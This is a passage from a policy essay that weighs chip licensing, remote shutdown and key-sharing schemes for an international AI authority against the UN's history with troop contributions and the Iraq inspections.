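If the country's researchers also improved their methods at the rate quoted in the MIRI draft's commentary, they would get 27 times as much from each calculation. The country could then do about twenty times as much useful training as when the embargo began. It would fall behind rivals that could still buy chips, but it could keep training AI.

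Licences work faster. In the version Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing, each chip can perform a set number of calculations before it shuts down or slows drastically until its owner enters a new licence. The licence can arrive on a physical device if the data centre has no internet connection. The issuer can refuse to renew it if, for example, someone has moved the chip to a forbidden country. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a version in firmware, the software built into a chip, could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with it or forge licences. A version in tamper-resistant hardware would be safer but would need several more years of research.

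How often the licences expire matters a great deal. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 calculations in:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 989 trillion) ≈ 10,100 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

A thirty-day licence would leave time for more than 250 runs of that size. The authority could therefore punish a government after a breach by refusing a monthly renewal, but it could not prevent the breach unless inspectors also knew what the chips were doing. The authority would have to approve further use about every two hours to prevent a breach by licence alone.

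The reasons that kept troops out of the UN's hands apply unevenly to these tools. The comparison in this table is an inference from the UN's history and the AI proposals:

| Reason for withholding troops from the UN | Would it apply to a military force for an AI authority? | Would it apply to remote control of chips? |
|---|---|---|
| The force might act against us | Yes, especially for the United States and China, which have the most to inspect | Yes, and a shutdown could hurt the whole economy |
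| We may need our troops elsewhere | Less, since raiding a data centre takes fewer soldiers than fighting a war | No, but a government may need its chips in an emergency |
| We distrust a shared commander | Yes | Yes, as distrust of whoever issues the licences |
| It costs too much | Less, if the force is small | Running the system may be cheap; adapting or replacing chips may not be |

Remote control removes the need to lend soldiers, but not the fear of being the target, which is probably the hardest of the four obstacles to overcome. Remote shutdowns would also hurt bystanders, as the embargo on Iraq did. According to the Arms Control Association, the embargo caused so much hardship that in 1995 the Council created a programme to let Iraq sell up to $2 billion of oil every 180 days for food, medicine and other civilian needs. Hospitals and banks may rely on the same data centres as a banned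 training run, and an authority that could not stop the run without cutting them off might hesitate to act.

Locks on chips would not remove the need for force altogether. National warships enforced the embargo on Iraq, and customs officers and police would have to catch chip smugglers. If a country made its own chips without locks, the authority would again depend on sanctions or another country's air force.

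### Who would hold the keys

A secure licence would carry a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Several governments could share that key. Suppose there are n of them and k must sign each renewal. The chips stop once this many refuse:

n − k + 1.

If all five of five governments must sign, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If three must sign, it takes three refusals. If one signature is enough, all five have to refuse, so a government can keep its own chips running by signing for itself. The number of signatures required, k, thus determines how many governments it takes to block the chips' operation, as the veto rule does for resolutions in the Security Council. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which several parties must jointly approve the release of a trained model.

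The authority's own staff could hold the key instead, which would give international officials a new kind of power. Hammarskjöld had wide discretion in the Congo, but he still had to persuade governments to supply troops. A director who could stop data centres from an office would not need to persuade anyone. The lack of an army would not prevent misuse of that power, so the limits would have to come from the rules on who signs and from courts or member states that could overrule the director.

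States could take some of this power back. A government can recall a battalion with an order, but it can't order a chip to keep running without a licence. Because it holds the chip, though, it could expel the inspectors, try to break the lock, or hide unlocked chips beforehand. The United States could restore its chips more easily, because the leading designers of AI chips are American companies and Washington could order them to supply new keys or firmware. China would have to defeat the controls or rely on its own chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a shared body to approve firmware updates and an open design that every party can check. These measures would help China detect a hidden override, but they would not stop the American government from giving orders to an American company.

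Destroying chips is harder to undo. Scher and colleagues mention the option of decommissioning existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips gone, no one would have to control access to them. Scher and colleagues chose a looser treaty so that people could keep using today's AI.

States can also abolish the body itself. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, and supervised it more closely. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, said the emphasis had moved to "supervising the executive chairman rather than controlling Iraq". In June 2007 the Council voted to close UNMOVIC as well. World Politics Review's *U.N.’s Decision to Dissolve UNMOVIC is a Mistake* argued for keeping a small group of inspectors that could expand for future missions. Closing an inspectorate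 is simple because its work stops. If members closed an authority that issued the licences chips need to run, every chip would stop too, unless the members had agreed on a way to unlock them. Members would surely insist on one, and each would want to know who could use it.

Governments would therefore have to give up most of their freedom to refuse when they installed the locks, much as Article 43 would have had them do when they ratified a special agreement. This makes the UN's history more useful for judging whether states would accept locked chips than for judging what the locks could do afterwards. The history suggests that they would be reluctant. One important difference is that a country that dominates the supply of chips can refuse to sell unlocked ones, whereas no one could make lending troops to the UN a condition of buying something a country needed.

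Compulsory locks on exported chips would have limits, because they would give China a strong reason to make its own chips faster. Even the suspicion of such locks has caused trouble. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for tracking devices in exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches.

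### Reassurance and worry

Under the UN, governments have kept control of their soldiers for eighty years, which might comfort people who fear a world body with too much power. The comparison is fair for an AI authority that has only inspectors, but a lack of soldiers would matter much less if the authority could shut down computing across the world.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, including the monitoring of AI training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. They suggest shared control, narrowly defined powers and openness as safeguards against abuse of the treaty. Their comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. Readers who doubt that it is coming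 would be accepting surveillance to prevent a dictatorship they consider unlikely.

Others worry that rules without force behind them are useless or worse. *Disarming Iraq*, published in 2002 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that "a weak inspection regime is worse than no inspections at all", because inspectors cannot destroy what they cannot find. Iraq was a poor example, since it no longer had the weapons. The argument may be better suited to AI, where late discovery would be much less useful. An inspector who finds a chemical weapons store two years late can still destroy it, but a training run may finish in weeks, and its owner can copy the resulting model and hide the copies.

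The Iraq case best supports the worry that powerful states will use force in the authority's name without its agreement. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified their invasion with the Council's resolutions, although most of the Council opposed it and the inspectors wanted more time. The MIRI draft's protective actions could lead to something similar, because the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

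A bargain that Mathews proposed in a 2002 paper for the Carnegie Endowment might reduce this risk. Under it, the United States would promise not to attack Iraq on its own as long as the inspections were working. An AI treaty could go further and forbid force until the authority's inspectors had confirmed a breach. A government that believed it had only days to prevent a catastrophe would probably ignore the rule, and some would say it should. But it would then have to defend the attack as its own decision, and could not claim to be merely enforcing the authority's rules.
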